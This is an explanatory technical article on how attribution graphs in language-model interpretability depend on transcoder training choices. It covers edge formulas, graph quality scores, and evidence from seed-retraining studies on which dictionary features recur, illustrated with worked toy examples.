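# How attribution graphs depend on the way their transcoders were trained

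## How a transcoder supplies the nodes and edges of an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one prediction. It starts from the tokens of a prompt (words or pieces of words), passes through intermediate steps, and ends at the token the model predicts next. Weighted arrows show how strongly each step pushed a later one up or down. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computation a trained neural network performs, use these graphs to find circuits, which are small groups of connected steps that account for a behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, gave the method its present form. One of its examples is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which an 18-layer research model completes with "basketball". In the graph, one route runs from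 "plays" and "sport" to steps that favour naming any sport, and another runs from the player's name to steps about basketball.

Those middle steps are units of transcoders, separate networks that researchers train afterwards to imitate parts of the language model, and not components of the model itself. Retraining the transcoders from another random start or at another size may produce different units, and therefore a different diagram of the same model. Deciding which parts of a traced circuit belong to the model requires knowing where the transcoder's weights enter the graph.

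### What a transcoder imitates

For each token, a transformer language model keeps a long vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. Attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token on its own. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, with the token index left out,

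$$x_{\text{mid}}^{l} = x_{\text{pre}}^{l} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{l,h}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{l+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_{\text{mid}}^{l}).$$

Each part only adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of all earlier parts' outputs. The whole graph construction depends on the stream being a sum.

Each neuron in an MLP computes one number from the residual stream using a nonlinear function, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the MLP's output. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it awkward to explain the model in terms of neurons. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

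A transcoder is a much wider network with the same input and the same target output as the MLP, but with only a few units active at a time. Researchers call its units features, and the full set of them a dictionary. The version for a single layer, the per-layer transcoder (PLT), computes

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

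ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of feature $i$, the pattern in the stream that it reads. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, the vector that it writes. The number $z_i$ is the feature's activation. Dunefsky and colleagues trained both matrices by minimising

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1,$$

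where the first term penalises wrong outputs, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Nothing in this loss compares how the two networks get to their outputs.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use the same two equations as transcoders but are trained to reconstruct their own input. An SAE therefore describes what the stream contains at one point and does not replace a computation. Much of the research on retraining concerns SAEs, and its results may not apply unchanged to transcoders.

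Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the resulting circuits. With $x^l$ for the stream that layer $l$'s encoder reads and $y^l$ for the MLP output there,

$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}x^{l}), \qquad \hat y^{\,l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l' \to l}\,a^{l'}.$$

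JumpReLU keeps a feature's value only if it exceeds a learned threshold. The training loss is the sum of $\|\hat y^{\,l} - y^l\|^2$ over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. A feature at layer 3 of an 18-layer model has one encoder direction and up to sixteen decoder directions, all learned during training.

Two numbers summarise how well a transcoder does this. L0 is the average number of features active on a token, and authors quote it either per layer or for the whole model: Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, gave their CLTs for a 36-layer model a budget of 360 active features per token, which comes to 10 per layer. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the reconstruction error by the variance of the target,

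$$\text{FVU}^{l} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^{l} - \hat y^{\,l}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^{l} - \bar y^{\,l}\|^2},$$

where $\bar y^{\,l}$ is the average output. Zero is perfect, and a transcoder that always outputs the average gets one. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had 10 million features in total, about 88 of them active on a token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

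### Nodes, errors and edges

Swapping every MLP output for its reconstruction gives a replacement model, but small errors build up through the layers. Even with the 10-million-feature CLT, the replacement model matched the 18-layer model's most likely next token on only half of a set of test prompts from which Ameisen and colleagues had removed the easy cases. They therefore build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They add back the missing part of each MLP output as a constant, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the added constants are specific to the input.

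The graph describes this repaired model. Its nodes are the token embeddings (the model's input vectors for the prompt), the features active at each token position, the output logits (the scores the model gives to candidate next tokens) and the error nodes. Each error node holds what the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one layer and one token position. It has only outgoing edges, so tracing backward stops there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, Ameisen and colleagues found error nodes almost everywhere on the scrambled tokens and could not trace where the refusal came from.

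Once the nonlinear parts are frozen, everything between two features is linear, and an edge has an exact weight. Write $a_s$ for the activation of the source feature, $d_s$ for its decoder direction and $e_t$ for the encoder direction of the target feature. For a PLT the edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; e_t^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, d_s .$$

Here $J_{s\to t}$ is a matrix (a Jacobian) that describes how a change to the stream at the source's layer and token reaches the target's layer and token through the frozen model. It is a sum over routes. Staying in the residual stream contributes the identity matrix. A route through an attention head contributes that head's attention weight times the matrix with which the head transforms what it copies. No route passes through an MLP, because the features have taken over that job. If the source and target sit on the same token and no attention is involved,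 the edge reduces to the formula of Dunefsky and colleagues, the source's activation times the dot product of $d_s$ and $e_t$ (leaving normalisation aside). An activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.5 give an edge of 1. For a CLT, the source writes at several layers before the target reads, and the edge is the sum

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{l_s \le l < l_t} e_t^{\top} J_{l \to t}\, d_s^{\,l} .$$

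The edges into a feature, plus the encoder's bias if it has one, add up to the feature's preactivation, which is its value before the threshold rule applies. One backward pass through the frozen model gives all edges into one target. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) implements this method. In exchange for exactness, the graph leaves out why the model attended to particular tokens. If a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends in "Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally" but doesn't show how the model located the earlier one.

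A raw graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes, which together carry about 80% of the influence on the output.

### Scoring a graph of five nodes

"Influence" has a definition, and both standard quality scores depend on it. Take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total entering the same target, so that each node's incoming weights sum to one:

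$$\hat A_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{u \to v}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{u' \to v}|}, \qquad B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I .$$

The powers of $\hat A$ count paths of one step, two steps and so on, so $B_{v,u}$ is the influence of $u$ on $v$ over paths of every length. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at token embeddings rather than error nodes. The completeness score is a weighted average, over all nodes with inputs, of the fraction $f_v$ of a node's normalised input that does not come from error nodes. Each node is weighted by its influence on the output, and the output itself has weight one.

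A made-up graph has one token embedding $e$, a feature $f_1$ and an error node $r$ in layer 1, a feature $f_2$ in layer 2, and an output $t$.

| Target | Incoming edges | Normalised weights |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $e$: 2 | $e$: 1 |
| $f_2$ | $f_1$: 3, $r$: −1 | $f_1$: 0.75, $r$: 0.25 |
| $t$ | $f_1$: 1, $f_2$: 2, $r$: 1 | $f_1$: 0.25, $f_2$: 0.5, $r$: 0.25 |

The influence of $f_2$ on the output is 0.5. That of $f_1$ is 0.25 directly plus 0.5 × 0.75 by way of $f_2$, which makes 0.625. The error node has 0.25 directly plus 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.375. The embedding acts only through $f_1$, so it inherits 0.625. This is the replacement score, and together with the 0.375 from the error node it adds up to one, as it must. For completeness, the error-free fractions are 1 for $f_1$, 0.75 for $f_2$ and 0.75 for $t$:

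$$\frac{0.625 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.75 + 1 \times 0.75}{0.625 + 0.5 + 1} = \frac{1.75}{2.125} \approx 0.82 .$$

The completeness score is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit to a node whose inputs are mostly explained, whereas a path counts towards replacement only if it contains no error nodes. On one real prompt, the 10-million-feature CLT of Ameisen and colleagues scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. Both scores measure how much of the graph's influence runs through features, but not whether those features correspond to steps in the model.

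### Where the trained weights enter

An active PLT feature without a bias has activation $a_s = e_s^{\top}x_s$, where $x_s$ is the stream at the place it reads. Substituting this into the edge formula gives

$$A_{s \to t} = (e_s^{\top} x_s)\,(e_t^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, d_s).$$

The language model supplies $x_s$ and $J_{s\to t}$. The other three quantities, $e_s$, $d_s$ and $e_t$, come from training the transcoder. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes the corresponding graph for SAEs as the matrix product $W = EJD$, where $E$ is the trained encoder, $J$ is the model's Jacobian and $D$ is the trained decoder. Error nodes also depend on training, since each one is the true output minus a trained reconstruction. Only the edges that run directly from a token embedding to an output contain no trained dictionary weights, and even their normalised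 weights change when the other edges into that output change.

Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same MLP output exactly and still produce different graphs. Suppose that an MLP's output on some token is the vector (3, 4). Dictionary A reconstructs it with one feature, which has activation 5 and decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). Dictionary B uses two features, one with activation 3 and direction (1, 0), the other with activation 4 and direction (0, 1). If a later feature on the same token has encoder direction (1, 0), it receives a single edge of 3 with dictionary A. With dictionary B it receives an edge of 3 from the first feature and nothing from the second. The total is the same because it depends only on the MLP output and the later feature's encoder direction, but the dictionary determines how many nodes share that total and in what proportions. If retraining also changes the later feature's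 encoder direction to (0, 1), the total becomes 4. The underlying model is the same in every case, and since neither dictionary leaves an error here, neither score would change.

Whether real dictionaries differ this much is an empirical matter, and it depends on choices that the researcher makes before training.

| Choice | What it affects in the graph |
|---|---|
| Seed | The random numbers from which the encoder and decoder directions start |
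| Width | How many features are available to become nodes |
| Sparsity rule and target L0 | Which features have a nonzero activation on a given token |
| Skip connection | Whether a plain linear map takes over part of the reconstruction and leaves the features the rest |
| Layer span | Whether a feature has one decoder direction or one for each later layer |
| Training data | On which kinds of text the reconstruction has to be good |
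| Initialisation | The scale and the directions at which the weights begin |

Published recipes also differ in details that researchers rarely mention when discussing the resulting circuits. Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens of pretraining text for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model, and about 16 billion tokens of mixed pretraining and finetuning data for the largest on Haiku. They shuffled individual tokens and found clearly worse results without shuffling. Zhuo and colleagues trained on 3.2 billion tokens of ordinary text, written-out reasoning and instruction data, and discarded tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of them the first token of a sequence. They initialized encoder weights from a range that depends on the size of the model's residual stream, while Ameisen and colleagues used a range that shrinks as the dictionary grows.

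### Three tests of whether a circuit belongs to the model

One way to test a circuit is to retrain the transcoder and check whether the same features and edges return. A feature that reappears from a new random initialization probably reflects something in the model or the data. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers some support from SAEs. Dictionaries trained on GPT-2 shared a large set of features across seeds, but the shared set collapsed when the same procedure ran on a GPT-2 with random weights. The test only works if the runs start from different initializations. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examined a type of SAE with a reputation for stability and found that the evidence came from runs that had started from identical dictionaries, so their final agreement did not show stability. Researchers must also decide what counts as the same feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski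 (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, require a cosine similarity above 0.7 (identical directions score 1) for both the encoder and the decoder.

A more direct test compares the graph's intermediate steps with the model's own. A graph that passes is faithful, meaning that the model performs the steps it shows rather than reaching the same output in a different way. This test is easiest in a small model whose circuit researchers already know. In a full language model, they can look for individual neurons that match a feature, or compare Jacobians to check whether the transcoder's output responds to small changes in the input as the MLP's does. Good reconstruction does not guarantee faithfulness. For example, an MLP that computes the absolute value of a number and a transcoder that passes the number through unchanged give identical outputs on data in which the number is never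 negative. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point about their own CLTs, which could have zero error on the training distribution and still compute a fundamentally different function.

Finally, a circuit should predict the effects of interventions. To test this, a researcher turns a feature off in the original model, or sets it to a negative value, and checks whether later features and the output change as the graph implies. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first. They also applied the same disturbances to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

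Neither test can replace the other, though both are hard to run because retraining takes a lot of compute and the model's true steps are mostly unknown. Retrained transcoders share a loss, an architecture and usually a dataset. If that combination rewards a particular shortcut, every seed can find it, and the same circuit will return each time without being faithful. A circuit can also be faithful but fail to reappear. If a dictionary is too narrow to cover everything an MLP does, two seeds may leave out different things, and each would then contain genuine steps of the model that the other lacks.

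Interventions depend on the dictionary more than they appear to. With attention frozen, removing a source feature changes its direct target by the same product of decoder, Jacobian and encoder that defines the edge, so Ameisen and colleagues describe direct edges as "nearly forced" to be confirmed. Dictionaries A and B above would both pass this test, although they divide the MLP's output differently. Knock-on effects, where the first feature changes a second and the second changes a third, are more informative, but the usual experiments on them are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues typically disturb whole groups of features, try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. Success under those conditions shows that a direction matters to the model, but not that the model computes it as a separate step.

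A graph may also describe a prompt correctly and still mispredict an intervention. Other parts of the model can compensate for the intervention, and the graph holds fixed the set of active features, which the intervention may change. Li measured the second problem on SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest features. Across five public pairs of SAEs from adjacent layers, switching off a single feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. On one pair from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the ordinary graph's prediction of the change in feature activations had a median relative error of 0.739, where predicting no change would score 1. Letting the set of active features update cut the error to 0.121. However, the updated graph was worse than the ordinary one at predicting how the model's preference between singular and plural verbs would shift, so intervention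 tests on features and on outputs can rank the same two graphs in opposite orders. These SAEs read the residual stream and don't replace an MLP, so the numbers for transcoders could be quite different.

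## Retraining with a new random seed: which features return

Two training runs of the same transcoder that use the same text in the same order and differ only in the seed usually end with almost the same reconstruction error. Their features are ordered differently, however, so feature 512 of one run has no relation to feature 512 of the other. Researchers have to match features between the two dictionaries before counting which ones returned.

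### Matching two dictionaries

Researchers mostly match features by direction. For decoder directions $d_i^A$ and $d_j^B$ from runs A and B, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(d_i^A, d_j^B) = \frac{d_i^A \cdot d_j^B}{\|d_i^A\|\,\|d_j^B\|},$$

which is 0 for perpendicular directions. The usual threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. That may sound generous, but in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size, so features rarely pass by luck.

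One procedure matches each feature in run A to its nearest neighbour in run B, and several features can share a neighbour. Another uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one assignment with the largest total similarity. The two can give different results. Suppose features A1 and A2 have cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.8 with B1, but only 0.3 and 0.2 with B2. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with B1, so both count as returning. One-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because 0.95 + 0.2 is greater than 0.8 + 0.3, and A2 then counts as missing because its similarity to B2 is only 0.2.

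This choice makes little difference on real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got essentially the same share of returning features either way. Whether researchers compare encoders, decoders or both matters more. Paulo and Belrose call a feature shared only if it has the same partner when they match encoders as when they match decoders, with both cosines at 0.7 or above. Gerasimov and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compare only decoders, which is an easier test to pass. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose and a strict count, and percentages from different papers would be easier to compare if more of them did so.

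The number of features counted as returning also depends on the threshold. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, a smaller share of features returned reliably in every type of SAE they tried, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosine similarities of matched features form two clusters, one high and one low, so a threshold between the clusters is less arbitrary than it would be on a smooth distribution. A high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that two features have the same function. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image model, recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test on the model's output.

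### Sparse autoencoders share a minority of their features

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30%.

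More runs recover some of the missing features, but slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an average run's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. As runs were added, a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline in this share better than one that falls to zero. This is weak evidence that some features would never return however many runs were added, since nine runs are not many to extrapolate from.

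Some of the features without a counterpart are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description accurately predicted where it would fire (a score of 0.865, against an average of 0.72 for the dictionary). Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and a vague description about characters inside longer words, so someone who had trained only the other SAE would have missed this feature.

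Overlap between seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose widened the dictionary or let more features be active at once, and rose when they trained for longer. On GPT-2, SAEs that keep only the $k$ most active features (TopK) agreed less across seeds than SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty on the total size of the activations. Starting SAEs from the same seed can hide these differences. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this partly explains why Balagansky and colleagues could match features well between those SAEs on neighbouring layers.

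Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had earlier been more optimistic. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, they described their training runs as robust to the random seed because the performance curves matched, meaning that at a given L0, SAEs from two seeds damaged GPT-2's predictions by about the same amount. They also compared the features, with mixed results. Ordinary SAEs, trained to reconstruct activations, learned similar features from both seeds, as did SAEs trained to preserve both the model's predictions and its activations in later layers. SAEs trained only to preserve the predictions learned quite different features from each seed, even though their performance curves matched as well as the others'. Similar performance curves are therefore poor evidence that the features are similar. The stability of the ordinary SAEs fits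 the later results, since Braun and colleagues used ReLU and an L1 penalty throughout.

### The same test on transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained per-layer TopK transcoders with $k = 64$ on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. At each of five widths, they compared two transcoders that differed only in the seed. A feature counts as returning if a single feature in the other run matches both its encoder and its decoder. The share of the dictionary and the last column below are calculated from their counts.

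| Width | Features that return | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Returning features that are not neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9.8k | 30% | 29.6% | 2.2k |
| 65k | 13.0k | 20% | 24.9% | 3.4k |
| 128k | 16.5k | 13% | 21.6% | 5.4k |
| 256k | 20.4k | 8% | 20.4% | 7.8k |
| 1M | 22.0k | 2% | 13.7% | 11.5k |

A dictionary thirty-two times as wide contains only about twice as many features that return. The share of activations is the more relevant column for attribution graphs because only active features become nodes. Of the 64 features active on a token, about 19 have a counterpart in the other run at the smallest width, and about 9 do at the largest.

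Neuron features, whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron in the model's MLP, return about 90% of the time at every width. For all other features, the rate falls from about 9% at 32k to about 1% at 1M. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that most features shared between seeds are neuron features and that widening a transcoder uncovers few new stable features. Their counts support this up to 256k. At 1M, however, slightly more than half of the returning features are not neuron features, and neither are 9.3k of the 12.2k returning features gained between the narrowest and widest dictionaries. These returning non-neuron features are still a tiny part of the 1M dictionary.

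Short training may explain some of the decline. At every width, these transcoders trained for 15,000 steps of 32,768 tokens, roughly half a billion tokens in total. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens for much smaller dictionaries and found that overlap grew with training. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found signs that many features had not moved far from their random starting directions. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the trained encoder direction of a typical neuron feature was almost perpendicular to its starting direction, but for the other features the median cosine between the two was 0.48. Different seeds give unrelated starting directions, so a feature that stays near its start has almost no chance of matching one from another seed.

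In Shabalin and Piotrowski's appendix, a JumpReLU transcoder of the same width had 67,000 features that returned in a second run, but only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 features therefore returned without matching a neuron, and they don't explain why. Most of the features that fired in a JumpReLU run, including those that matched no neuron, had rotated well away from their starting directions. The claim that only neuron features are reproducible therefore seems specific to one way of training transcoders.

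The JumpReLU rule may not explain why more features returned, because the researchers trained that transcoder with different code, which sets different initial weights. When they trained a TopK transcoder with the same code, 28,000 features returned, against 21,000 in their main setup. These counts don't account for the many features trained with the different code that hardly ever fired. In a check on about 200,000 tokens, only 83,000 of its TopK features fired at all, compared with 202,000 of its JumpReLU features. If the returning features are among those that fired, about a third of the features that fired returned under either rule. In the main setup, nearly all features fired and 8% returned. The training recipe may matter as much as the sparsity rule, but two seeds on one layer don't provide enough data to separate their effects.

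The same researchers trained two SAEs on the output of this MLP, again with TopK and 262,000 features, and 4.8% of the features returned. The share was slightly higher for transcoders under similar conditions, so the low overlap in the SAE literature is less likely to be peculiar to SAEs.

### Which features return in nearly every run

Two runs show only whether a feature returned once. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each one returns. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features, $k = 64$ and 1 billion tokens in the same order. For a feature $i$ of one chosen run, the reappearance rate is the fraction of the other $N = 95$ runs that contain a sufficiently similar decoder direction:

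$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A feature counts as stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, with an average rate of about 0.75. So in a comparison of two runs, about a quarter of the features would lack a counterpart, but fewer than half of those would be unstable. The single comparisons on transcoders above must also mix features that never return with features that happened to be absent once.

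Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings (such as words that start with "Tro") 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Descriptions of stable features more often concerned phrases and constructions. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, told the two groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100.

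To measure how much stable and unstable features each contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of features and put the weakened reconstruction back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one to make up for the unstable group's lower activity. Removing even a large number of unstable features barely changed the reconstruction and made next-token prediction only modestly worse. Removing far fewer stable features did much more damage. A researcher who examines only the most influential features should therefore find mostly stable ones, at least in this SAE.

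As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features dropped early and then levelled off at about 8%. The sparsity rule had a larger effect. A ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and a similar L0 had 0.3% unstable and 81% stable features, in agreement with Paulo and Belrose, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 features at this layer left the stable share between 43% and 45%, so the steep decline in Gemma's transcoders does not occur in all wide dictionaries. On Pythia 160M, however, nearly half the features at one layer were unstable at the largest width.

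### How a plane can return without its directions

A feature may fail to return because the second run didn't learn what the feature represents, or because it learned to represent the same thing with different features. The difference is easiest to see in two dimensions.

Suppose part of an activation always lies in a plane, and its angle varies evenly around the full circle. Feature activations can't be negative, so a dictionary needs at least three directions to reach every point in the plane. Run A learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and run B learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction in A is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in B, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature returns at a threshold of 0.7, even though both dictionaries cover the same plane exactly.

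Suppose two runs reconstruct a vector of length 1 at 30 degrees, (0.866, 0.5). Run A uses its features at 0 and 120 degrees, with activations 1.155 and 0.577. Run B uses its features at 60 and 300 degrees, with the same two activations. Both reconstructions have zero error and use two features with the same total activation. Averaged over the circle, the training loss is the same for A, B and any rotation in between, so the random start determines which set of features a run learns.

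If the data instead sat only at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, run A would need one feature per token with activation 1, while run B would need two, each with activation 1. The L1 penalty would be twice as large for B, and training would tend to push it towards A's directions. Sparsity can therefore select particular directions, but only if the data favour them. TopK doesn't penalise the size of an activation, and a large $k$ leaves more room to use two features where one would be enough. This may partly explain why TopK runs agree less, and it would be consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' observation that raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%.

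The choice between A and B would be visible in an attribution graph. If these are decoder directions and a later feature on the same token reads the direction (1, 0), that feature receives edges of 1.155 and −0.289 from two features in run A, and edges of 0.577 and 0.289 in run B. Both pairs add up to 0.866, but only run A's graph has a feature that inhibits the target.

To look for such cases in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues first measured how many dimensions a set of decoder directions occupies. If $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th singular value in the total, the effective rank is

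$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big),$$

which equals the number of dimensions when the directions spread evenly over them. With sets of equal size, unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 in the 768-dimensional stream, and stable features about 620. They then took the $r$ main directions of one run's unstable features and asked how much of another run's unstable features those directions capture:

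$$\text{EV}^{a \to s}(r) = \frac{\|P_a(r)\,X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2}.$$

Here $X_s$ holds the unstable decoder directions of run $s$, and $P_a(r)$ projects onto the main directions of run $a$. For the two toy runs above, the expression equals 1 at $r = 2$, although no single feature matches. In the real SAEs, the directions from one run described the other runs' unstable features almost as well as that run's own. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one run worked about equally well on the others.

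Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show that the mechanism can produce the effect by itself. The dataset contained 80 true features in general position in 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a shared plane. They trained SAEs on it from several seeds, and every run recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, but the plane itself returned much more consistently than expected by chance.

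### Artefacts or arbitrary coordinates

Features that fail to return may be artefacts of the random start that tell us nothing about the model, or they may be arbitrary coordinates for something real, like the directions in runs A and B. Low matching scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, found an average matched cosine of about 0.35 across SAE seeds and interpreted this as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions, but artefacts would also give a low score. Convincing descriptions of some of the missing features don't help much either, because Gerasimov and colleagues obtained high description scores even from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights.

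The recurring subspace is better evidence for the coordinates reading, and another experiment also supports it. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs and initialized new SAEs with those that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAEs reconstructed about as well as ordinary ones, but the training also moved some features towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions contribute to reconstruction. However, an SAE initialized with the least reproducible features did worse than one initialized with random weights, so these features do not make a good dictionary on their own.

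Arbitrary coordinates seem the more likely explanation for much of the unstable group in GPT-2's SAEs. This claim is limited, because an effective rank of 450 to 500 out of 768 leaves far more freedom than a plane does, and two sets of directions can share so large a region without encoding the same information. The removal tests also suggest that whatever these features encode has little effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

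Transcoders are a harder case. The encoders that stayed close to their random starts suggest that many TopK features are artefacts, but the 54,000 unexplained features in the JumpReLU runs show that a transcoder can reproduce much more than the model's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the features that failed to return span a common subspace, which would require testing encoders as well as decoders. The missing features seem to matter little in GPT-2's SAEs, but they may matter more in transcoders, because they account for 86% of activations in those with 1M features.

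How a researcher should treat a node that has no counterpart in a second run depends on which of the two readings is right. If the node is one of several arbitrary coordinates, the researcher should merge it with the other features that cover the same region and interpret only the sum of their edges, which was 0.866 in both runs of the toy example. If it is a leftover of the initial weights, merging would only label noise, and the researcher should count the node towards the part of the MLP that the graph leaves unexplained.

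## Retraining with a new random seed: how much of the graph carries over

Two dictionaries with few features in common could still produce equivalent graphs if the features of one are mostly combinations of the features of the other. Training two complete sets of transcoders from different seeds and tracing the same prompt with both would test this directly. No published study appears to have done this for a language model. Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders at only one layer, so they could not compare edges between features, which connect two layers.

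The closest experiment is in Li, a single-author preprint. It uses SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, which replace MLPs, and each of its graphs covers only the step from layer 3 to layer 4 of Pythia-70M. Its results therefore only suggest what might happen with transcoders.

### Eight pairs of SAEs

Li trained eight pairs of TopK SAEs on about 200 million activations, with one SAE of each pair at layer 3 and the other at layer 4. Every SAE had 16,384 features, with 32 active on each token. Six pairs started from different initial weights. They also saw the data in slightly different orders, because each run shuffled its activations separately within chunks of a million. The last two pairs started from the same weights and differed only in the shuffling, so comparing them isolates the effect of data order.

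All eight pairs reconstructed the stream almost equally well, with an FVU of about 0.11 at layer 3 and 0.16 at layer 4. But at a strict cosine similarity threshold of 0.9, only 20% of the layer-3 features had a counterpart in a run with another seed, compared with 30% between the two runs with the same initial weights.

At each token, the graph is the matrix $W = EJD$. Its entry $W_{ji}$ is the rate at which the preactivation of feature $j$ at layer 4 changes with the activation of feature $i$ at layer 3. This entry differs from an edge in a transcoder graph in two ways. The Jacobian $J$ includes the MLP between the two layers, and Li doesn't multiply by the activation of feature $i$, so weakly and strongly active features count equally. $W$ has an entry for every pair of features, about 268 million, but at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them connect two features that are active on the token.

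### Translating one run's graph into another's

Suppose that every decoder direction of run A is a combination of a few decoder directions of run B, and that the same holds for the encoder directions. In matrix form, $D_A = D_B M$ and $E_A = N E_B$, where column $i$ of $M$ lists how much of each B decoder goes into A's feature $i$, and the rows of $N$ do the same for encoders. Substituting both into the definition of the graph gives

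$$W_A = E_A J D_A = (N E_B)\,J\,(D_B M) = N\,W_B\,M.$$

Run A's graph is then run B's graph multiplied by two sparse maps. The Jacobian is the same for both runs because they describe the same language model. This holds even if no feature of A has a counterpart in B and the two dictionaries differ in width. One-to-one matching is the special case where each column of $M$ and each row of $N$ has at most one nonzero entry, and no two features of A use the same feature of B.

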